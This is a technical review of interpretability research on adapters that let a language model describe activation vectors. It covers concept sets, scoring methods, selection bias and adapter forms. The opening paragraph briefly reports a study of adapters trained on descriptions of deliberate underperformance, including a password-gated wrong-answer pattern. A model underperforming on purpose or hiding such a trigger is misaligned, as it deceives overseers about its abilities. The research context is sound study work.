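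An adapter's bias reflects the descriptions it was trained on. For a vector of zeros, $f(h) = \alpha h + b$ returns only $b$. With the adapter that Pepper's group trained on topics, Llama-3.1-8B then writes "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin". With one trained on Llama Scope labels, it writes "references to specific locations and their characteristics". So when a vector is weak or unclear, a topic-trained adapter is likely to make the model describe a specific person, work or event. Training on descriptions of behaviours has a similar effect. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trained an adapter on descriptions of deliberate underperformance and applied it to two new models. The output mostly had the right structure but repeated details from the training set, such as answering questions about current events incorrectly unless the prompt includes a password.

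The table shows the effect on SAE features. It gives generation scores for scalar affine adapters on features that none of them had trained on, with six candidate descriptions per feature.

| SAE features tested | Untrained method | Trained on topics | Trained on the same SAE family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire, Llama-3.1-8B | 36.4% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Llama Scope, Llama-3.1-8B | 30.1% | 39.3% | 46.1% |
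| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 9B | 28.5% | 17.1% | 38.9% |

On Llama, training on topics gives roughly half the benefit of training on SAE labels, but on Gemma it makes results worse. A more flexible adapter trained on topics reached 26.1 per cent on Gemma, still no better than the untrained method. Detection scoring is less favourable to topic training, even on Llama. For Llama Scope features, the topic-trained adapter had an F1 score (which penalises both missed texts and false alarms) of 0.52, against 0.58 without training.

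Topic data have one advantage over SAE labels. Many SAE features respond to a particular token, and Pepper and colleagues noticed that an adapter trained on them often just names the current word when applied to ordinary text. The topic vectors all come from the same token, a line break, so they train the adapter to describe information other than the current token.

Adding more behaviours and grammatical patterns to the list would help only if a single vector contains enough information to describe them. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) give some reason to doubt that it does in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*. They trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to write text that activates a given direction, using the subject model's activations as the reward and no written labels. It failed to activate 29 per cent of SAE features related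 to lists and tables, but only 0.1 per cent of topic features. They conjecture that some directions do not determine the context in which the feature becomes active, so any method that reads one direction at a time will have difficulty with them.

Behaviours were less of a problem in the same study. A judge model saw eight of the generated texts and picked the right concept from ten options for 96 per cent of 334 concepts found in text and 84 per cent of 119 persona behaviours. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the researchers took differences of mean activations for the first group and trained the vectors for the second. But 84 per cent is far above the 10 per cent expected from guessing, and the model had not trained on steering vectors of either kind. Behaviours can evidently have readable vectors if someone builds them from examples of the behaviour.

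### Another model's knowledge

Claude wrote the descriptions from the titles alone, without access to Llama's or Qwen's activations. De Schamphelaere and colleagues call labels written by people or language models "a guess about what activations contain". If Llama-3.1-8B does not associate Heine with "Die Lorelei", its activation for Heine cannot contain that association, but the training loss still rewards the adapter for getting the model to mention the poem. The adapter may therefore learn to get the describing model to elaborate on whatever name it recognises.

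Pepper and colleagues asked four Qwen-2.5 models to describe topics without naming them, then searched the whole list of topics using each description. They report that the right topic was among the first 100 results 93 per cent of the time for the model with 7 billion parameters and 98 per cent for the one with 72 billion. So even the smallest of the four knew most topics well enough to describe them recognisably. However, the models had a whole sentence in which to express what they knew, and the activation at one line break may hold much less of that knowledge.

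Other methods also depend on outside text to some degree. Natural language autoencoders learn to describe an activation so that a second model can rebuild it. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), they begin training on Claude's summaries of the preceding text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) replaced an earlier set of questions and answers about details of the user's prompt with questions about how a model's own chain of thought continues.

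### Other ways to evoke a concept

Every vector in fifty-thousand-things comes from a request for information. A model may represent the same concept differently in a story, an argument or a line of code, and training on only one kind of prompt doesn't expose an adapter to that variation. Several recent concept sets use other kinds of text, but most are for testing introspection or steering (pushing a model's output towards a concept) rather than training adapters.

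The smallest change is to the prompt's wording. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) uses "Here is a word:" followed by the word, averages the activation over the word's tokens, and subtracts the average computed the same way for 99 baseline words. The resulting vector should represent the word itself more than the start of an explanation.

A larger change is to replace the general mean with a matched contrast. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, do this for 500 abstract concepts. For each one they collect a set $P$ of 20 sentences that exemplify it and a set $Q$ of 20 that exemplify a contrasting concept, and compute

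$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} h_p - \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} h_q.$$

In one of their examples, $P$ consists of sentences about deterministic algorithms and $Q$ of sentences about probabilistic ones. Both sets are about algorithms, so that subject largely cancels and the vector represents the difference between the two types. The negative of this vector also has a clear meaning. This method needs 40 sentences per concept instead of one request, and someone has to choose a suitable contrast each time. For another 500 concepts, all concrete nouns, Hahami and colleagues used the "Tell me about" request with 50 baseline words.

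The text doesn't have to name the concept. In *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), GPT-5-Mini writes two similar passages for each of 58 concepts. One hints at the concept, and the other hints at something unrelated. The hint for "Dog" mentions floppy ears and a love of chasing toys. Because the passages don't name the concept, a vector computed from them cannot simply encode the word. *Pixel Auto-Encoder* (2026), whose method renders activations as small pictures, averages activations from many synthetic texts for each concept, all generated with the word's sense specified. Specifying the sense deals with ambiguous titles like "Bit", and averaging reduces the influence of any one sentence.

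The sets also differ in the kinds of concept they contain. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) extends Lindsey's 50 words to 821, but all are single common nouns. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) uses 512 concepts from an earlier benchmark, in five classes that include moods and personas. The 334 text concepts in the study by De Schamphelaere's group come from AxBench, a steering benchmark. As *MetaSteer* (2026) explains, AxBench takes its concepts from the features of Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, so a researcher who uses them still depends on the features an SAE learned.

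Monson, Azim and Adebayo (2025) drew the concept list in *Atlas*, which is the closest in size to Pepper's, from language-model training data. They had a model tag 44 million short passages of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. They grouped about 14 million distinct tags into clusters, discarded the incoherent clusters and merged near-duplicates. This left 33,732 concepts, each with a short name and a description.

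| Set | Concepts | Coverage | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty-thousand-things | 49,637 | encyclopedia subjects | training adapters |
| *Atlas* | 33,732 | subjects found in training data | annotating training data |
| Hahami and colleagues | 1,000 | concrete nouns and abstract concepts, half each | training and testing introspection |
| *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* | 821 | common nouns | testing introspection |
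| *Efficient and accurate steering* | 512 | fears, areas of expertise, personas, moods, favourite places | testing steering |
| De Schamphelaere and colleagues, from AxBench | 334 | text concepts from SAE features | testing descriptions of vectors |
| De Schamphelaere and colleagues, behaviours | 119 | persona behaviours | testing descriptions of vectors |

The sets with moods, personas or behaviours contain hundreds of concepts, whereas scalar affine adapters kept improving as the number of SAE training pairs grew to 20,000 or 30,000. These sets are therefore probably too small to replace the encyclopedia list as training data. They would be more useful as a supplement to it, or as a test of whether an adapter trained on topics can describe anything else.

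*Atlas* has a large list of concepts but no vectors for them. Because each concept is attached to passages, a researcher could compute its vector by running the model under study on those passages, averaging the activations and subtracting the overall mean. The vectors would then reflect how the concepts are used in many kinds of text. Monson and colleagues also label passages for tone, which a list taken from an encyclopedia includes only as a topic. Their list has its own bias towards academic subjects, with 38 per cent of it classed as science and another 15 per cent as technology under the Library of Congress classification.

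## Scoring a description

Work on adapters uses four scores, none of which depends on how plausible a description sounds. Generation and detection scoring test a description against the behaviour of an SAE feature. Retrieval and reference agreement compare it with an existing answer.

### Generation scoring

EleutherAI, a research group, described generation scoring in a July 2024 blog post. A language model reads the description and writes ten texts to fit it, and the score is how many of them activate the feature. Pepper and colleagues use the following version.

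1. Ask the model under study, in an ordinary prompt, for a very short conversation between a user and an assistant that exhibits the description.
2. Put the conversation into the model's chat format and run the model on it once.
3. Compute the feature's strength at every token except the marker that opens the text, where some SAEs give spurious readings.
4. Count a hit if the strength is above zero at any of these tokens.

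If $s_t(x)$ is the feature's strength at token $t$ of text $x$, the hit rate of a description over $n$ texts is

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_t s_t(x_k) > 0\right].$$

Coverage is more lenient. It is 1 if at least one text is a hit and 0 otherwise, averaged over features.

A high hit rate is good evidence that the description is related to the feature, because the texts are new and their writer saw only the description. The test also requires no stored examples, so it suits adapters, which work from the vector alone.

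But a hit can be weak, and it can come from any token. A conversation about the history of an operating system also contains dates and version numbers, and the score doesn't show which of these activated the feature. A description that correctly states when the feature is strongest also gets no extra credit. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) shows the effect of ignoring strength, though it tests detection rather than generation. For each of 80 synthetic features, it pairs a correct explanation with one that differs only in swapping which of two scenes activates the feature more strongly. A scoring rule that uses strength scored 0.42 higher than yes-or-no detection, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives credit for ties.

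A description can have a perfect hit rate and still be unreadable. In Pepper's study, one candidate label for a 70B feature has a hit rate of 100 per cent, but its full text is "My existence or presence is". A low hit rate can also be hard to interpret. EleutherAI's researchers found that many explanations of GPT-2 features led to no activating sentences, and they could not tell whether the explanations lacked necessary context or the model writing the sentences had produced poor examples.

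### Detection scoring

Detection scoring starts from existing texts, some of which activate the feature. A judge model reads the description and predicts which ones do. Paulo and colleagues express the idea behind it by treating a description as a binary classifier. Precision $P$ is the share of texts the judge accepts that really activate the feature, and recall $R$ is the share of activating texts that the judge accepts. The F1 score combines them:

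$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Paulo's group used 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts per feature, taking ten activating texts from each tenth of the range of activation strengths. In a balanced set like this, a judge that accepts every text has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67. An F1 of 0.6 is therefore worse than the score from accepting every text.

Unlike the hit rate, F1 falls when a description leaves out some of what activates the feature. It is worse at detecting descriptions that are too broad, because most features are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active on one text in 10,000, and a label fits those texts plus an equal number that don't activate it. A sample of 100 random non-activating texts has only about a 1 per cent chance of including one that fits the label, so the label will almost always get a perfect score. EleutherAI's researchers recognised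 this weakness and tried drawing the non-activating texts from those that activate features with similar decoder directions, but they had not finished developing that method when they published.

Scores also depend on the choice of texts and judge. Pepper's group took their texts from Neuronpedia, and they note that detection reuses the kind of examples the original labels were written from. This probably gives those labels an advantage over an adapter's descriptions. Their judge was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model, and Paulo's group found that smaller judges give lower scores.

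As a check, Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 explanations fitted particular texts. Detection scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the human ratings. Fuzzing, a variant in which the judge decides whether the right tokens are marked, reached 0.69. The researchers recommend using more than one score because the scores fail in different ways.

### Comparing with a known answer

Contrastive vectors have no SAE feature to activate, but their topics are known, so Pepper's group test whether the topic can be identified from the description. They use GTE-large, an off-the-shelf model that turns a text into one vector, so that texts with similar meanings have nearby vectors. For each of the 49,637 topics, they embed one document containing the article's title and all of its descriptions. They then embed the adapter's description and rank the topics by their similarity to it. Recall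 at 1 is the share of descriptions for which the right topic ranks first, and recall at 100 is the share for which it ranks in the first hundred. Random guessing would score 0.002 per cent and 0.2 per cent respectively.

Recall at 1 is a strict test of whether a description is specific. The description "a German poet" might rank Heinrich Heine's article in the top hundred, but is unlikely to rank it first. A description that names Heine but gives the wrong century would probably still retrieve the right article, so the score is a poor measure of whether added details are correct. It may also favour adapters trained on topics over the untrained method, because the documents contain descriptions in the style those adapters learned.

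Reference agreement is a judge model's verdict on whether a description matches an existing label. It takes little work to measure because it doesn't require running the model under study or collecting activating texts, but it assumes the label is correct. Meng and colleagues give an example of a feature whose Neuronpedia label is "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while their system describes it as "forever". The most active token in the feature's top texts is always the word "forever", so their system's description is more exact. A strict judge would mark it as an error, and even a lenient judge like theirs cannot show that a description is better than the label.

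### Why generation and detection prefer different labels

A toy example in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) helps explain the disagreement. A neuron responds to pets, and the test set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The F1 column below is calculated from the paper's precision and recall figures.

| Explanation | Precision | Recall | F1 |
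|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| cat | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |

For a neuron that activates on texts about pets, the descriptions "pet" and "dog" have the same precision, and "pet" and "animal" have the same recall. Generation scoring behaves like precision. Every text about a dog activates the neuron, so "dog" gets a perfect hit rate even though it misses cats. "Animal" might also do well if a model asked to write about an animal tends to write about dogs.

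Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests for scores. One randomly removes half of a correct concept's positive labels, which makes the concept too specific. The other doubles the number of positive labels, which makes it too generic. A sound score should fall in both tests. Only five of 18 scores passed, including F1. They conclude that evaluations based on newly generated inputs favour concepts that are too specific. They also found that correlation, one of the scores that passed, no longer fell for concepts that were too generic when strongly activating inputs were oversampled. Detection scoring also oversamples activating texts, so F1 may not pass the tests in that setting.

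Pepper's group observed the same disagreement in adapter output. They picture a feature as having a core of concepts that activate it strongly and a periphery of related concepts that activate it less reliably. The best label for detection covers some of the periphery, because the judge then accepts more activating texts with few added false alarms. The best label for generation names something in the core, because a text written from it is most likely to activate the feature. The table shows two features from the 70B model, with the winning labels for detection and generation.

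| Candidate description | F1 | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Technical and historical explanations of software and technology" | 0.86 | 0% |
| "Windows operating system release history and timeline" | 0.00 | 100% |
| "Syntactic formatting patterns in programming languages" | 0.95 | 0% |
| "SIMD instruction patterns in assembly code" | 0.17 | 100% |

(SIMD instructions apply one operation to several numbers at once.) These examples are extreme cases, taken from the five largest disagreements among 1,000 features for each of two adapters. But in 17 of the 20 largest disagreements for each adapter, the label that scored best on generation also came from a higher injection scale than the one that scored best on detection.

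The core-and-periphery account fits the second feature better than the first. An F1 of 0.00 means the judge accepted essentially none of the activating texts as about Windows releases. If Windows releases were the core of the feature, some of the stored texts should have been about them. The judge may have been too strict, or the feature may respond to something else that texts about Windows releases contain.

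The disagreement also affects how to read published results. Pepper and colleagues choose the best description separately for each score, so the hit rate and F1 in one row of their results often belong to different descriptions. An adapter that scores high on both may not have written any single description that does.

Testing texts that fall outside the label as well can make generation less favourable to narrow labels. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), a model writes one set of texts that should activate the feature and another that should not, and the score is the difference in average peak activation between them. With the label "dog", the second set might include a text about a cat, which would activate the pet neuron and lower the score. This method depends on the model writing good near-misses, and EleutherAI's researchers warned that language models don't do this reliably.

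### Picking the best of several candidates

An adapter run at six injection scales produces six candidate descriptions for each vector. Reporting the best one seems reasonable as long as it is scored on different texts from those used to choose it. Otherwise, the score will be too high.

Suppose that all six candidates are the same label, that its true hit rate is 0.5, and that each copy is scored on ten texts. On average a copy gets five hits, but some get six or seven by luck. Let $F(k)$ be the probability that one copy gets at most $k$ hits. The probability that all six do is $F(k)^6$, so the average score of the best copy is

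$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9}\left(1 - F(k)^6\right) \approx 0.70.$$

Nothing about the label has improved, yet its score has risen by 20 points. The same formula gives the effect for other labels.

| True hit rate | Average best score of six copies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 |

The bias is smaller when the candidates differ in quality. If one has a true rate of 0.9 and the other five never produce a hit, the first is selected almost every time and its score averages about 0.9, matching its true rate. Uncorrected scores are therefore inflated more for a repeated label than for a varied set of candidates.

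Detection scores are also noisy for individual features. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) repeated the scoring with different random draws of activating texts and measured the share of variation in scores that came from stable differences between features. A share of 1 would be perfect consistency, and anything below 0.5 counts as poor. Detection was the most stable of the paper's four scores overall, but it reached only 0.18 on one model and 0.07 on the other. Averages were much more stable. On the first model, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four very different collections of text. An average over many features can therefore be informative even when individual scores are not, but choosing the best label for a feature depends on individual scores. The paper recommends reporting the number of independent draws and at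 least one measure of stability.

The remedy in the ICML 2026 version of Pepper's paper is to use two random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices).

1. Score all six candidates on texts generated with one seed, and keep the winner.
2. Generate ten new texts for the winner with another seed, and report only its score on those.

In the example, the reported score now averages 0.5, whichever copy won. Retrieval doesn't need the second step, because a given description always gets the same rank.

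Coverage remains uncorrected in the ICML version, and it rises quickly with the number of attempts. A description with a true hit rate of 5 per cent has a 40 per cent chance of at least one hit in ten texts. Six such descriptions, with ten texts each, have a 95 per cent chance of at least one hit between them. The paper's experiment comparing adapters trained on single layers with one trained on all layers also omits rescoring, under a protocol that uses less compute. Pepper and colleagues warn that the hit rates from this experiment are inflated and comparable only with each other.

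### Why the training-label score fell from 63 to 50 per cent

The February 2026 preprint reports the best candidate's score without rescoring it. It gives 63 per cent for the training labels of the 70B model, compared with 50 per cent in the ICML version. Rescoring explains only a small part of that fall, because the preprint's baseline uses the original label plus five paraphrases, while the ICML version's uses six copies of the original label.

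| Baseline, 70B model | February preprint | ICML version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original label, six copies | 54.8% | 50.0% | −4.8 |
| Original label and five paraphrases | 63.4% | 60.4% | −3.0 |
| Untrained method, six scales | 49.1% | 48.1% | −1.0 |

When the baseline stays the same, the score falls by 3 to 5 points. The rest of the 13-point drop comes from switching baselines. The changes are about the size that selection bias would produce, with the largest fall for identical copies, although each figure has a sampling error of more than a point. The falls are well short of 20 points, probably because many labels have a true hit rate near 0 or 1, where luck has little effect.

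### Baselines for a fair test

A hit rate means little by itself, since it depends on the SAE, the prompt and the model that writes the texts. Pepper's group compare their adapters with three baselines:

- the untrained method at six scales, with the range of scales chosen for that method in a small trial run;
- the original label repeated six times, which after rescoring simply measures the label's own hit rate;
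- the original label with five paraphrases by a language model, which shows how much of a gain comes from having six different wordings to choose from.

Every method gets six candidates, which go through the same selection and rescoring, so that an adapter with six attempts isn't compared with a label that had only one.

The paraphrases are the hardest baseline to beat. They are also the most relevant, because an adapter's six candidates differ from each other too. Rewording the label raises the score by 10 points on the 70B model without adding any information about the feature. On Gemma 2 9B, the best adapter scores 38.9 per cent, which is well above the repeated label's 32.6 but no better than the paraphrases' 39.1.

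Paulo et al. add a useful baseline by scoring explanations taken from other, randomly chosen features. Some features are active on so many texts that almost any description would match some of them, and the random explanations show how much of a score comes from that alone.

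## Choosing the form of the map

An adapter's form determines how much its treatment can vary from one vector to another. Pepper and colleagues compared six forms, from one that leaves the vector unchanged to one with a full matrix of weights. The best form depends on the training vectors. A full matrix gives the best results on contrastive vectors, but it overfits on SAE decoder directions, fitting its training examples much better than new ones.

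### Six maps and their sizes

The table gives the number of trained values in each map, first for activations of length $d$ and then for Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 entries.

| Map | Formula | Trained numbers | With $d = 4{,}096$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | $f(h) = h$ | 0 | 0 |
| Scale only | $f(h) = \alpha h$ | 1 | 1 |
| Scalar affine | $f(h) = \alpha h + b$ | $d + 1$ | 4,097 |
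| Scalar affine plus low rank | $f(h) = \alpha h + UV^\top h + b$ | $d + 1 + 2dr$ | 528,385 at $r = 64$ |
| Low rank only | $f(h) = UV^\top h + b$ | $d + 2dr$ | 528,384 at $r = 64$ |
| Full affine | $f(h) = Wh + b$ | $d^2 + d$ | 16,781,312 |

The bias $b$ has 4,096 entries, one for each entry of the activation. The matrix $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 entries. $U$ and $V$ each have 4,096 rows but only $r$ columns, where $r$ is the rank. At rank 64, $U$ and $V$ together have 2 × 4,096 × 64 = 524,288 entries, and the bias and the scale bring the total to 528,385.

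The low-rank term first computes $V^\top h$, which measures how far the activation points along each of $r$ learned directions. Then $U$ multiplies each of these $r$ numbers by a learned output vector and adds up the results. A map with this term can therefore treat $r$ directions differently from the rest.

Keeping $\alpha h$ as well helps because a low-rank-only map can send different vectors to the same output. For example, take $d = 3$, $r = 1$, $V = (0, 0, 1)^\top$ and $U = (2, 0, 0)^\top$. The low-rank term adds twice the vector's third entry to the first entry of the output. Both $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$ have a third entry of zero, so a low-rank-only map sends both to $b$, and the describing model gets the same input for each. With $\alpha = 5$, adding $\alpha h$ gives two different outputs, $(5, 0, 0) + b$ and $(0, 5, 0) + b$. In 4,096 dimensions, a low-rank-only map of rank 4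 loses all but four directions.

The full affine map includes all the others as special cases. Setting $W = \alpha I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, gives the scalar affine map, and $W = \alpha I + UV^\top$ adds the low-rank term. So in principle a full map can fit the training data at least as well as any of the others, but this does not guarantee that it will do well on vectors it has not seen.

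### Losses on held-out vectors

Pepper's group trained the maps on four sets of vector-label pairs and measured the loss on held-out vectors. The Llama Scope column combines two SAEs at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. The topics are the contrastive vectors from fifty-thousand-things, computed at the same layer. The Gemma columns are for SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where $d$ is 3,584.

| Map | Llama Scope | Llama topics | Gemma Scope, 16,000 features | Gemma Scope, 131,000 features |
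|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 4.834 | 3.858 | 5.382 | 5.478 |
| Scale only | 4.543 | 3.523 | 5.377 | 5.454 |
| Scalar affine | 1.787 | 1.366 | 1.960 | 2.008 |
| Scalar affine + rank 4 | 1.694 | 1.293 | 1.976 | 1.932 |
| Scalar affine + rank 16 | 1.637 | 1.247 | 2.024 | 1.890 |
| Scalar affine + rank 64 | 1.619 | 1.205 | 2.075 | 1.879 |
| Scalar affine + rank 256 | 1.622 | 1.195 | 2.156 | 1.947 |
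| Rank 4 only | 2.002 | 1.811 | 2.221 | 2.151 |
| Rank 64 only | 1.646 | 1.247 | 2.144 | 1.896 |
| Rank 256 only | 1.642 | 1.217 | 2.211 | 1.968 |
| Full affine | 1.743 | 1.160 | 2.327 | 1.986 |

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each token of the known description. If the logarithm is natural, as is standard, a loss of $L$ corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-L}$ per token. On Llama Scope, this probability is about 0.8 per cent for the identity map, 17 per cent for the scalar affine map and 20 per cent for the best map. The sets have different labels, so losses are comparable only within a column.

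By far the largest drop in every column comes from adding the bias. Pepper and colleagues put its share of the total improvement at about 85 per cent. To get this figure, divide the drop from adding the bias by the drop from the identity map to the best map:

$$\frac{4.543 - 1.787}{4.834 - 1.619} = \frac{2.756}{3.215} \approx 0.857.$$

The same calculation gives 80 per cent for the topics, 96 per cent for the larger Gemma SAE and nearly 100 per cent for the smaller one, so the figure is not always 85 per cent.

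The bias is the same for every vector, so it cannot distinguish one feature from another, and the 85 per cent figure is not its share of a description's content. But a model that expects a short label in the usual style will give much higher probabilities to the words of almost any label. The comparison does not include a map that ignores the vector altogether, $f(h) = b$, which would show how much of the drop comes from style alone.

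The low-rank term gives a smaller improvement. On Llama Scope, the loss falls from 1.787 to 1.694 at rank 4 and to 1.619 at rank 64, and increasing the rank to 256 doesn't lower it further. The term $\alpha h$ matters most at low ranks, as the three-dimensional example suggests. Without it, the loss at rank 4 is 2.002 instead of 1.694, which is worse than the loss of the scalar affine map, which has a ninth as many parameters. At rank 256, the difference is only 0.020.

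### Why a full matrix overfits on SAE directions

On Llama Scope, the full map has a loss of 0.64 on its training data and 1.743 on held-out vectors. It gives a typical token a probability of about 53 per cent in the descriptions it trained on and 17 per cent in new ones. The scalar affine map has almost no gap between its training and held-out losses.

Stopping the training early doesn't solve the full map's overfitting. After one pass through the data, the full map had a validation loss of 1.691, compared with 1.661 for a scalar affine map with a low-rank term, which kept improving until the end of the third pass, when it reached 1.619. Pepper's group also found that the full map overfitted to a similar extent whether they reshuffled the data before each pass or kept the order fixed.

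They conjecture that the full map essentially learns a lookup table. If a training set has no more than 4,096 vectors and none of them is a weighted sum of the others, then for any choice of outputs, some matrix $W$ maps each vector to its chosen output. Such a matrix could give every feature its own soft token without capturing any general relation between directions and meanings. The two Llama Scope SAEs have about 164,000 features in total, which is too many for a perfect table, but the full map still has about 100 parameters per feature. The scalar affine map, which scales and shifts every vector alike, has one parameter for every 40 features.

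The Gemma results fit this account, in that more labelled directions can support a more flexible map. On the smaller SAE, with about 16,000 features, the scalar affine map has the lowest loss, and the loss rises steadily as the rank of the added term increases. The full map, which has almost 800 parameters per feature, has the highest loss of the maps with a bias. On the SAE with 131,000 features, a low-rank term helps up to rank 64, much as it does on Llama, and the full map is slightly better than the scalar affine one.

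### Why the same matrix works on topics

The topic set has 44,673 training vectors, which gives the full map about 375 parameters per vector, almost four times as many as on Llama Scope. Yet the full map has the lowest loss of all on the topic set, 1.160, so the ratio of parameters to vectors evidently isn't enough to predict overfitting.

Pepper's group compared topic vectors with SAE decoder directions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. About 200 directions account for more than 90 per cent of the variance of the topic vectors, while the SAE decoder directions spread over nearly all 4,096 dimensions.

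When the vectors lie in a small subspace, most of the matrix has no effect on the training loss. Suppose that every training vector is a combination of $k$ fixed directions, so that $h = Pz$, where $P$ has $k$ columns and $z$ has $k$ entries. Then

$$Wh + b = (WP)z + b,$$

and the output depends on $W$ only through $WP$, which has $d \times k$ entries. With $k = 200$, that makes 4,096 × 200 = 819,200 effective parameters instead of 16.8 million, or about 18 per training vector. A lookup table for 44,673 topics would not fit in so few.

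The losses in the topics column support this. If the vectors lay exactly in a subspace of 200 dimensions, a term of rank 200 or more could do anything to them that a full matrix does. The map with a rank-256 term comes close to the full one, with a loss of 1.195 against 1.160. The vectors have some variance outside the 200 directions, which may account for the gap.

There was another possible explanation. Each topic has about 17 descriptions, whereas an SAE feature has a single label. A map that has to fit 17 different wordings for the same vector might find it harder to memorise any of them. Pepper and colleagues tested this with two experiments on full maps:

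- They trained on the topics with only one label per vector, the title of the article. A gap between training and validation loss did appear, but the validation loss continued to fall throughout the run.
- They gave each Goodfire SAE feature six labels, the original and five paraphrases by a language model. The map still overfitted. Its validation loss reached a minimum about 36 per cent of the way through the first pass and then rose. By that point training had used each vector about twice on average, each time with a different wording.

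The map did not overfit on topics when the extra labels were removed, and it still overfit on SAE features when labels were added, so the number of labels isn't the cause. The researchers conclude that the cause is dimensionality. Their evidence is good but indirect, since neither experiment changed the dimensionality of a dataset. Noise could also be the cause, because SAE labels are much noisier than the topic descriptions and a flexible map has more capacity to fit the noise. The second experiment does not rule this out, because paraphrasing a bad label produces six bad labels. A more direct test would be to train a full map on SAE features that all lie close to a low-dimensional subspace.

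### Transfer from one kind of vector to another

The subspace that protects the full map from overfitting also limits where the map works. On Llama Scope features, the full map trained on topics has a generation score of 22.1 per cent, compared with 30.1 per cent for the untrained method. The scalar affine map trained on the same topics scores 39.3 per cent.

A likely reason is that training on topics determines what $W$ does to the 200 or so directions that topics occupy but barely constrains what it does to the others. If SAE directions were spread evenly over the space, a typical one would have only 200/4,096, or about 5 per cent, of its squared length inside the topic subspace. The full map's effect on the remaining 95 per cent would be close to arbitrary. The scalar affine map avoids this problem because the $\alpha$ it learned from topics applies equally to every direction. On detection,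 however, it too scored below the untrained method.

Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in *Are All Models Multimodal?*, when they tried to pass speech from one frozen language model to another. A small adapter converted audio into soft tokens for the first model, and a linear bridge converted those into soft tokens for the second. When they fitted the bridge on the adapter's output, the best pair of models had a word error rate of 3.22 per cent on clean recordings. When they fitted it only on vocabulary tokens or text, all 628,167 transcriptions had a word error rate of at least 50 per cent.

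Bridges fitted on the output of one speech adapter also did badly with another, failing completely in 14 of 16 combinations. But a single bridge fitted on both adapters' outputs worked for both. Kielian and colleagues therefore concluded that the form of the map was flexible enough and the training data were too narrow.

The results for Gemma are less clear-cut. The table gives hit rates in generation scoring for the larger Gemma Scope SAE and recall at 1 for held-out topics.

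| Map, Gemma 2 9B | SAE-trained, tested on SAE features | Topic-trained, tested on SAE features | Topic-trained, tested on topics | SAE-trained, tested on topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar affine | 38.9% | 17.1% | 46.9% | 3.2% |
| Scalar affine + rank 64 | 32.8% | 26.1% | 74.1% | 0.3% |
| Full affine | 37.0% | 16.5% | 81.3% | 0.4% |

On Gemma, as on Llama, the full map does best on topics when the maps are trained on topics. But on SAE features, none of the topic-trained maps beats the untrained method, which scores 28.5 per cent, and the scalar affine map only matches the full map. The scalar affine map treats all directions alike, so a lack of coverage can't explain its poor result. The cause may be a bias that steers Gemma too strongly towards encyclopedia subjects. Pepper and colleagues report the poor transfer but don't explain it.

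The last column also shows that maps trained on SAE features hardly ever identify a topic, even though those features span nearly the whole space, so covering the directions isn't sufficient. Their training labels describe general categories of text, and a description of a category rarely picks out one article. The scalar affine map still does best, placing the right topic among the first hundred results 46.5 per cent of the time, compared with 17.7 per cent for the full map and 14.7 per cent for the one with a low-rank term.

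### A lower loss can come with a worse score

The Gemma results give another reason for caution. Among the three maps trained on the larger SAE, those with lower loss have lower hit rates. The map with a rank-64 term is lowest on both measures, the full map is in the middle, and the scalar affine map is highest. The 1.9-point difference in hit rate between the scalar affine and full maps is within the margin of error, but the map with a rank-64 term is six points behind the scalar affine map, which is too much to attribute to chance in the scoring.

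The two measures can diverge because the loss measures how closely a map reproduces the wording of the existing label. If that label is vague or wrong, a more flexible map may lower its loss by learning the labeller's habits, but text written from its descriptions will not activate the feature any more often.

On Llama, whether adding a low-rank term to the scalar affine map helps depends on the model and the score. For the 8B model, the scalar affine map did better on generation and the two maps tied on detection. For the 70B model, the low-rank term raised the hit rate from 66.8 to 69.7 per cent but lowered the detection F1 from 0.760 to 0.747. Both 70B differences are about twice the sampling error of a single score (1.3 points and 0.007), so they are suggestive but not conclusive. A low-rank term is therefore worth trying when there are enough labelled directions, but a lower validation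 loss isn't enough reason to keep it.

### One map for every layer

Each layer changes the residual stream, so each might need its own adapter. Pepper's group trained a scalar affine adapter for each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers on that layer's Llama Scope features, then trained one more on the features of all 32 layers together. This shared adapter did not receive each vector's layer number.

| Adapter | Hit rate | Coverage |
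|---|---|---|
| Untrained method | 41.0% | 70.2% |
| 32 separate adapters, each tested on its own layer | 64.7% | 89.2% |
| One adapter for all layers | 65.7% | 89.4% |

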